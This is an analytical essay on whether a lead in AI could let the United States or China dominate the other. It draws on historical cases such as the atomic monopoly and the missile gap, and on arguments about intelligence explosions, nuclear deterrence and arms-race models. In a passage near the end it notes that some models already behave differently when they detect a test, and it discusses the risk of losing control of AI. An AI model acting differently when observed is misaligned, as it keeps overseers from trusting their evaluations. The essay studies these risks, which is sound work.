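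Adoption by firms is the hardest of these to compare because the usual figures measure it only indirectly. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, but a factory can buy a welding robot without using a language model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese. But closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025, and large companies often buy directly from the developer. A free download also doesn't always lead to use. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 64 AI chips, which few firms have. These figures therefore don't rule out the possibility that the country that leads in models is behind in using them.

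### The lead since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and in February it briefly matched the best American system on Stanford's measure. Observers have announced the end of the American lead several times since then. In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, but CAISI found it weaker than GPT-5 and even the older Claude Opus 4 at cyber and software tasks. In July 2026 Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in response to Kimi K3. By mid-September new American models had pushed Kimi K3 from third place to ninth. It had also taken over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to NIST (2026), while the best publicly released closed models succeeded in six or seven.

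The first step of the claim, that one country can gain a clear lead, holds for publicly released models. The United States leads on broad indexes and in both American and British government tests, usually by four to nine months. No single company has as clear a lead, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another.

The second step, keeping the lead long enough to use it, is harder to judge. The United States has stayed ahead in the almost two years since R1, but only by continually releasing better models. According to Epoch AI's figures, no level of general ability reached by publicly released American models remained exclusive to them for much more than a year, and most remained so for about six months. Six months is little time to reorganise an army or an economy, though a lead of that length would matter more in an intelligence explosion.

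## Historical evidence on technological leads and dominance

No country has yet had time to turn a lead in AI into power over its rivals. Therefore, evidence for the last two steps of the claim, from a lead to power and from power to domination, has to come mostly from older technologies.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

In the usual account of technology and power, one country makes a breakthrough, its firms dominate a new and fast-growing industry, and the profits make it more powerful than its rivals. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls this the leading-sector theory. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) names the historian Paul Kennedy among those who popularised the theory. If the theory is right, the contest in AI is about inventing the best models and keeping them from rivals.

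Ding studied past industrial revolutions to find lessons for AI. He told a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that all the evidence pointed away from the standard account. His rival theory, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is that general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use, make a country much richer only after they spread. That takes decades because firms have to reorganise around them. Early electrified factories, for example, often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the buildings. So the country with plenty of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a brewery or a shoe factory benefits most, even if somebody else invented it.

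Ding compares the two theories in three periods. In the first industrial revolution, the standard account credits Britain's inventions in cotton and iron. Ding credits the spread of machinery through many trades. Britain managed this because it had so many capable mechanics, even though France had better elite scientific schools. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. American manufacturers had widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. In the 1980s, Japan took most of the world market for memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses' wider use of computers.

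He infers that no country can monopolise AI and that the United States should put more effort into training and adoption, and less into exclusive control of the frontier. He also thinks China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so comparisons of papers and patents make it look stronger than it is. Current adoption figures are too indirect to confirm this. China's planners seem to agree with him that diffusion matters, since their AI Plus policy is mostly about it.

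Ding's cases are good evidence that the country that invents a technology doesn't automatically win, but weaker evidence about domination, because he measures success mainly in economic terms. A leading industry can also matter more in war than for peacetime growth. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in 1914, German factories used a process that German chemists had recently invented to make explosives from nitrogen in the air. Germany still lost, but it could hardly have fought for four years without this process.

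Europe's early industrialisation, by contrast, did lead it to dominate much of the world. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third, according to CNAS (2021). By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. Diffusion explains this well, because the gap was between industrialised countries and the rest. The United States and China are both adopting AI, so the case may be a better warning for countries that can't afford to adopt it.

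### Navies that owned the technology and misused it

Armed forces have to reorganise before they benefit from an invention. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz applies his adoption capacity theory, which predicts how fast a military innovation will spread and whom it will help, based on its cost and how much an organisation must change to use it. Organisational change can be hardest for the strongest power, because its senior officers owe their careers to the old way of fighting.

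The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world with battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier was a floating airfield that could attack by itself. Prussia gained an advantage on land in a similar way. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move troops quickly. The others then copied it, though copying isn't always so easy. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers the American way and failed.

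Horowitz expects a first mover's advantage to last when a technology is expensive and purely military, like stealth aircraft, and to fade when companies everywhere have commercial reasons to develop it, as they did with railways. In 2018 he left open which pattern AI would follow. Both now fit parts of it, since open-weight models spread freely while the best chips remain scarce. He also limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task. A general system could help a military reorganise by writing software and drafting plans, but senior officers could still refuse to carry out those plans.

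### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but this was not enough to dominate the Soviet Union, which did not give way on the questions that mattered most to it. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and in 1948 Czech communists took power with his support. That June he blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for eleven months and did not threaten to bomb Moscow.

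One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. Department of Energy (1993) figures put the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Even these figures overstate the early force. In April 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The first mass-produced model entered production only in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin. The country also had only about thirty bombers that could carry an atomic bomb in early 1948, and the B-29s that Truman sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis were not among them.

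The Soviet army was the other great obstacle. In May 1949 a committee under an Air Force general completed the first systematic study of what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, 1949). The committee thought strikes on 70 cities might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. But it concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet troops could still advance quickly into Western Europe. It expected most Soviet citizens to rally behind their government.

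President Truman also showed restraint. In 1946 his government offered to put atomic energy under international control, on terms that Moscow rejected. He kept the bombs in civilian custody and reserved the decision to use them for the president. Some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but he never adopted the idea.

Given that restraint, a supporter of the claim can fairly reply that the United States never fully exploited its monopoly, so nobody knows what a more ruthless government could have achieved. The stockpile grew thirteenfold in the two years after 1947, which suggests that a government bent on domination could have built more bombs sooner and then issued an ultimatum. But it would have been threatening a country that had lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. The monopoly may also have had limited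 uses, such as discouraging Stalin from shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin, but protecting a city from a rival takes much less power than governing that rival.

The difficulty of making bombs is the part of this history that applies least to AI. A developer can copy a finished model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow, so an AI monopoly might not begin with a long period of scarcity.

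The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The United States then sought security in better weapons, including the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles, and by 1967 it had 31,255 warheads. Norris (2013) writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each technical advance, so American superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

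### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans feared they were falling behind, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he said that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim, and the American defence secretary told Congress that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

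Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history that the CIA released in 2011, compared the official estimate of February 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that later analysis found:

| Middle of | Actual number | Air Force's estimate | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

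The joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts had watched the Soviet Union test its first ICBM repeatedly and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile weighed about 500,000 pounds, and its very cold propellant could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

The American armed services also had a stake in how large the Soviet missile force appeared. In an August 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. Parkinson and Potter observe that the estimate's many dissenting footnotes supported each service's short-term interests.

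The argument continued even though no missiles were visible. CIA analysts calculated that a force of about 500 ICBMs would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and found no sign of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that American intelligence must be missing it. Reasoning like this is hard to refute, because any failure to find missiles can be taken as evidence that they are well hidden. The search also did damage. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

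Better evidence eventually came from satellite photographs and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who told his American and British contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the American intelligence estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high, according to a later estimate published by the State Department, which found that the first Soviet ICBM never had more than four launchers in the field.

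John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. As president he expanded the American missile programmes, even though his defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, suggested buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force eventually bought 2,433. Norris considers rivalry between the American services a main cause of the growth in missiles, so the false belief in a Soviet lead does not fully explain it.

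Soviet engineers were also hurrying. On 24 October 1960, a new ICBM exploded on its launch pad, killing the head of the Soviet missile forces and dozens of others, many of them engineers. Officials wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution and had let technicians repair the missile while it was full of fuel. Khrushchev's boasts had helped to provoke an American build-up that left his country further behind. He put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs.

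Intelligence about a rival's progress can err in either direction, so a government should not always discount it. American intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, then overestimated Soviet missiles about a decade later. Both mistakes came from a lack of information, which is a reason to fund better intelligence before funding a race. Anyone can test a publicly available Chinese model, so an AI gap among released models is easier to check than a missile gap was, though secret models would be as hard to count as hidden launchers.

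### A historian's reading of the present

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the present resembles the years of the atomic monopoly, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. His main example of an American advantage is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In June, he expected China to lack an equivalent for at least six months.

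Ferguson worries most about what the weaker side might do. He thinks Truman showed striking restraint in the 1940s and sees much less of it in Washington now. Chinese leaders who feared a crippling cyberattack might act first. He suggests they could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist, in order to gain control of TSMC's chip factories without an invasion. To avoid this, he wants the two governments to agree on arms control for AI and to stop the most dangerous models from spreading.

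The history supports Ferguson's fear less well than he suggests. The United States had a real monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, and the Soviet Union did not strike first. It spied, built its own bomb and waited. China has even more reason to wait if the American lead is short, and Anthropic itself expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. The history also weakens Ferguson's hope for negotiations, since by his own account the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He answers that China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September slightly supports his view.

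Ferguson's best evidence about domination comes from this year's war in Iran. The Pentagon said that American forces used AI to help find targets and struck more than 2,000 in four days. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and when Ferguson wrote, the United States had found no acceptable way to reopen it. He suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's role, so the war is better evidence about military superiority in general than about AI. Even so, the United States had the best AI models in the world, and a much weaker state continued to defy it.

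### A small and selective sample

Ding studies three industrial revolutions, and there has been only one nuclear monopoly. If inventing the most important technology of an age made a country dominant one time in three, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) that none of three independent cases showed it. Finding no dominance in three cases therefore would not rule out a considerable danger.

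Historians also choose their cases after they know the outcome. A technology has to spread before anyone calls its arrival an industrial revolution, so a study of industrial revolutions is likely to find that spreading matters. Ding developed his theory from the same cases he uses to support it, although his book adds a statistical analysis. Comparing AI with electricity or the atomic bomb cannot establish which kind of technology it is. People who make the first comparison tend to expect slow change and many winners, while those who make the second tend to expect a short and dangerous race.

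The older technologies did help to improve themselves to some extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, machine tools made better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design chips. But people still did the inventing, which limited the pace of progress. Ding's argument depends on a similar limit, because diffusion is slow when skilled engineers are scarce. If AI systems could do those engineers' work, including improving AI, a country might gain more from a six-month lead than Britain did from a lead of several decades. Its rivals could also use such systems to catch up, if they had access to them and enough chips to run them.

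## Arguments that AI could give one state a decisive advantage

The main arguments that AI could let one state dominate all others start from the possibility that AI will take over the work of improving AI.

### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority great enough for complete world domination, as Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of his chapter on the subject. Its holder could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, one decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. He noted that leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The first project may therefore finish before the second has started if AI gets from human level to superintelligence in weeks, but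 if that takes decades, several projects will be at about the same stage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that circulated widely in the technology industry and in Washington. The strongest version of the argument has four steps, of which the first two develop Bostrom's reasoning and the last two are mainly Aschenbrenner's:

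1. AI systems take over AI research. Hundreds of millions of copies fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.
2. The leader reaches superintelligence first, so a lead of months comes to equal years of ordinary progress.
3. The leader uses superintelligence to improve its weapons, its hacking and its factories, and rivals cannot match the results.
4. It becomes able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons or stop them in flight, so nuclear deterrence no longer protects them.

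For the third step, Aschenbrenner draws on the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on military power in his series. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

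The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Technology only partly explains the Spanish victory, because the Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed much of the population they were fighting.

Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was using the same forecast to raise money for an investment fund. That gave him a motive to exaggerate, but the argument should still be judged on its reasoning.

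### What a lead of months would be worth

A decade of progress in one year means that research is going ten times as fast as before. At that speed,

lead in years of ordinary progress = lead in calendar years × 10.

If AI compressed a decade of research into a year, the American lead in publicly released models, usually four to nine months, would equal about three to seven and a half years of progress. That is a big lead, but far smaller than the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years. A gap that size would require a lead of two to three calendar years, which roughly fits Aschenbrenner's own estimate. For six months to equal 20 years, research would have to go 40 times as fast. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore holds only if research accelerates much more than tenfold, or if a single invention is so powerful that the leader doesn't need general superiority.

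The country that is behind also speeds up. If China went through the same explosion in AI capabilities six months after the United States, it would be six months behind throughout. The gap in capabilities would be enormous while the United States was progressing fastest and would shrink as its progress slowed. The US government would have about six months to do something irreversible with its lead.

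Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce an intelligence explosion. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and the performance of AI models has tended to rise with the logarithm of the resources used, so each equal gain takes several times the resources of the one before. They expect hardware and electricity to eventually limit the rate of progress. Someone who expects an explosion can answer that the logarithmic pattern holds when developers add computing power to a given method, while automated researchers would be finding better methods. But researchers have to test new methods on chips, so even a million brilliant researchers sharing the same data centres would spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

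*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a Substack essay, adds a technical reason to expect slower progress than in Bostrom's fastest case. When he wrote, many people imagined AI as explicit code that could rewrite itself within hours, but today's models need long training runs. On this view, reaching superintelligence will probably take months or years, with several projects working toward it at the same time.

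The first step looks less speculative than it did in 2014. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), the security scholar Jon Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at about zero. He argued that computers do not care about anything and so lack the judgement that people bring to politics and war. Progress in 2026 has made that forecast look far too confident. An AI could also improve a state's missiles without caring about the war they are used in.

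### How long rivals would go without

In a comment that Grace included with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies normally spread before a small group can use them to overpower everyone else. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

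This objection is weaker against a state. Growing from $1 billion to $10 trillion takes a 10,000-fold increase. Four American companies now plan capital spending of more than $700 billion in a single year, and growing from that to $10 trillion takes only about a 14-fold increase. Christiano also argued, in the discussion of Grace's summary, that a firm rich enough to threaten the world would probably have its assets seized by force. That argument applies to a company but not to the American government, which would be doing the seizing.

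Theft is a more serious problem for the argument, as Aschenbrenner recognised. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms, or even the weights of an automated AI researcher. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and move faster than the United States by taking fewer precautions. He concluded that the laboratories must be locked down. Until they are, his argument supports spending on security at least as much as spending on speed, because a faster American programme would also give Chinese spies more advanced technology to steal.

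Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a similar assessment in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He wrote that companies were far from ready to stop theft by a sophisticated state, and that countries behind the United States would mainly lack computing power. On this account, a lead in chips would last longer than a lead in ideas. A follower could match the leader's quality with a stolen or open-weight model, but a country with ten times as many chips could still run ten times as many copies.

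On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same flaws. Still, two companies made the same kind of discovery at about the same time, which is evidence against the idea that one developer would have such capabilities to itself for years. It is weaker evidence against a national monopoly, because both companies are American.

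The announcement also illustrates a distinction that *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* draws between public and covert capabilities. A state can threaten others with a known bomb, but a secret way to read a rival's messages stops working once the rival learns of it and changes its codes. Many of the cyber advantages that AI could bring are covert, so the leading state could use them to spy or to strike, but would struggle to use them for open blackmail without revealing them.

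### Turning inventions into power

Even if the leader keeps its superintelligence to itself for a while, it still has to build things. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the 2025 collection, imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for swarms of drones. Somebody must set up the factories and settle the many details of production, and the armed forces must then make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and don't share everything they know, and more intelligence does not remove those conflicts.

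Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots have fully automated labour, economies might grow by tens of per cent a year and robot factories could turn out billions of drones. But economic growth takes time to produce dominance. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year is almost 14 times as large after ten years, while one growing at 3 per cent is only a third larger. After six months, the faster economy has grown by 14 per cent, which is too little to make a rival surrender. Growth would therefore make the leading state dominant only if that state kept its rivals from automating for years.

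Hacking avoids this delay because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, working without human help, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test favoured the attackers, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. The result is still good evidence that AI can now do real damage to ordinary computer systems. It is much weaker evidence that AI could do the same to an alert enemy's military networks, and almost no evidence that it could damage equipment that isn't connected to any network.

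### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear deterrence works if a country that has suffered a surprise attack can still hit back. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* breaks this into three conditions: the attacked country's leaders must be able and willing to order the response, enough weapons must survive, and the damage must matter to the attacker. A state seeking domination has to prevent at least one of these conditions from being met.

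Aschenbrenner mostly challenges the second condition. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and tiny drones to slip into enemy territory and sabotage weapons there. Robot factories might also build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat all this, even if the attacker had a superintelligence. A threatened state could add decoys and keep its bombers in the air. It could isolate its command systems more strictly from networks and send orders with codes on paper. If the oceans became transparent, it could move its missile submarines into a lake. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities ahead of time, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already reacted to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered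 torpedo.

His best point is that nobody can rehearse such an attack. Suppose the target has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 200 is about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). With a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, it rises to 82 per cent. The attacker's leaders would have to risk their own cities on a judgement about which figure was right, based only on simulations. AI could improve those simulations, but it could not replace a real test.

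One good reply to Fearon is that countermeasures work only if the defender builds them before the attack, and submarine programmes take many years. He admits that delays could matter in conventional war, but they could also matter in nuclear war if a rival's abilities jumped within months. Some of his measures, such as keeping bombers airborne, are quick, but smuggling bombs abroad in a panic would be extremely dangerous.

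The other reply is that people cannot list everything a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues borrow a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat deterrence. But he objects that if we assume AI could have any power that physics allows, no policy makes sense, including racing to build it, because nobody could trust even their own government with such an AI. This seems right as an argument about policy, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

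Even if Fearon is correct, AI could change who wins limited conflicts. He compares war between conventional powers to wrestling, where strength decides, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In such a crisis, the side that cares more about the outcome can beat the side with the better army. This is why North Korea, with a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. A country with superior AI might take territory that its rival doesn't consider vital. Better targeting could also help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such a war could be a disaster for everyone involved and still not give the winner control of the world.

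Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or even radiological weapons. The United States and China would have a common interest in preventing that, though the same AI would have many peaceful uses that neither wants to give up.

### Race to win

People who accept most of the four steps disagree about what a state should do. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race, partly for safety. He considers a treaty between Washington and Beijing fanciful, because any government that took superintelligence seriously would also see how much it could gain by breaking the agreement. He thinks a comfortable American lead would give developers time to check their systems, and suggests they might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Later, the United States could impose safety rules on everyone else, much as it once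 offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs.

On current measurements, a six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead. Rendall and colleagues also object that the plan assumes China would not start a war to stop the United States from becoming dominant, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety, although Trump's administration has shown little concern about aligning a superintelligence. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

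Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives a different reason for developing AGI quickly in her chapter of the 2025 collection. She argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments can only guess at what their rivals have. This uncertainty drives the security dilemma, and she blames it for much of the trouble between Washington and Moscow from 1945 to 1962. A short and fairly open development period would give leaders less time to misjudge each other. AGI could then make crises safer by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. If both sides' models gave similar forecasts, the two governments would at least be arguing from similar expectations.

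Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. But a state that thinks it is in a race has good reason to hide both, and Kreps admits that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short even if no one hurries. Brundage disagrees with her about speed. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. He adds that external testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months.

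### Threaten to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a decisive advantage is possible in theory but doubt that rivals would let anyone reach it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state seemed close to dominance, others would disrupt its project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from seeking a monopoly. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* agrees that leading AI projects are currently easy to sabotage.

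A threat of sabotage deters only if the threatened state knows what would trigger an attack and believes that it would work. Both are doubtful here. An intelligence explosion might take place inside data centres without any change visible from outside. Cyberattacks may only delay a project, since its owners can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Bombing American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like peaceful research, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country doing so. They think such an attack more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

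Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state can't easily deter secret sabotage if it can't tell who carried it out. He suggests that a leading state could protect itself by hardening and hiding its facilities, by threatening retaliation, or by offering rivals transparency and a share of the technology. Hardening and hiding facilities would undermine the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, because their deterrent works only while everybody's data centres stay vulnerable.

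Sabotage also makes sense only if a government doubts that its nuclear weapons will keep protecting it. A government that agrees with Fearon can let its rival build superintelligence and rely on its missiles for protection, while one that agrees with Aschenbrenner may think its missiles will soon be useless, which is a reason to act while they still work. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that deterrence is about to fail could cause a war that the technology itself would not.

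Brundage would tie the threat to agreed standards instead. States would define what counts as dangerous development, verify compliance by accounting for large quantities of chips, and respond to violations with measures ranging from trade restrictions to force. This would make it much clearer what triggers a response. But it requires the sort of agreement that Aschenbrenner thinks is impossible, and Brundage himself sees little interest in one.

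### Refuse to race

The two arguments against racing are hard to reconcile. Arbel and Tokson say that there is no race to win, because AI has no finish line and leads don't last. This is persuasive for commercial AI, since customers can switch models easily. But Arbel and Tokson also write that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, so their case against racing to build it rests on safety, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

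Rendall and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the dangers of racing than on the lack of a prize for winning, and they give reasons for each of three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that a race would encourage secrecy and leave less time to solve alignment.

The simplest risk is being overtaken. According to the paper, there is little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint to beat China might push China into the race.

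War could also start in ways other than a deliberate attack on the leader. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind might let AI handle part of its nuclear launch process. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of nuclear retaliation, is a precedent. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had disabled its forces, so both sides would expect to win. Because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, a race would raise the stakes of the already dangerous dispute over the island.

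Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AI carries the risk of losing control of the technology itself, which would harm the winning country along with the rest. Alignment takes time and computing power that a racing developer would rather spend on making its system more capable. Some models already behave differently when they detect a test, which makes hurried testing even less reliable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who fear defeat might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. If many developers each have to judge whether a system is safe to release, the least careful one may release it even if the others would not.

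A state that shows restraint cannot be sure its rival will do the same. Rendall and colleagues infer China's intentions partly from its public statements and actions, which would look much the same if it had a secret programme. They also accept that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make any ban hard to enforce. A government could still act on one of their proposals, sharing methods for controlling AI, without trusting its rival. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. Sharing AI control methods could be worthwhile for the same reason, although some of them would also make a rival's models more useful.

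## Models of rivals who trade safety for speed

Researchers have tried to work out when rivals who understand the danger of AI would still sacrifice safety for speed. They model the race as a mathematical game and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Nobody has data on how such races end, so the percentages below are not forecasts, but they help show which assumptions make a race dangerous.

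### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a short model that several later ones build on. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first. The winner's AI then has a probability of 1 − s of causing a disaster that ruins every team equally.

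A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − D, which would be worth slightly less than s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

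s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets s to D/e, or to 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

A lead of 0.2 means the leader could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a follower that took none. If enmity is 1, the leader sets its safety at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader sets its safety at 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that tried for a safety of 0.6 would lose, because the follower would get only 0.3 by giving up but could win with a safety of almost 0.4.

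Lower enmity helps the leader as well as the follower. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest reducing it by having developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make. If the winner gave half to causes that both teams valued as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. Two governments could agree to share the benefits of AI for the same reason, but each would have to trust the other to keep its promise after winning, when the winner might be too powerful for anyone to make it comply.

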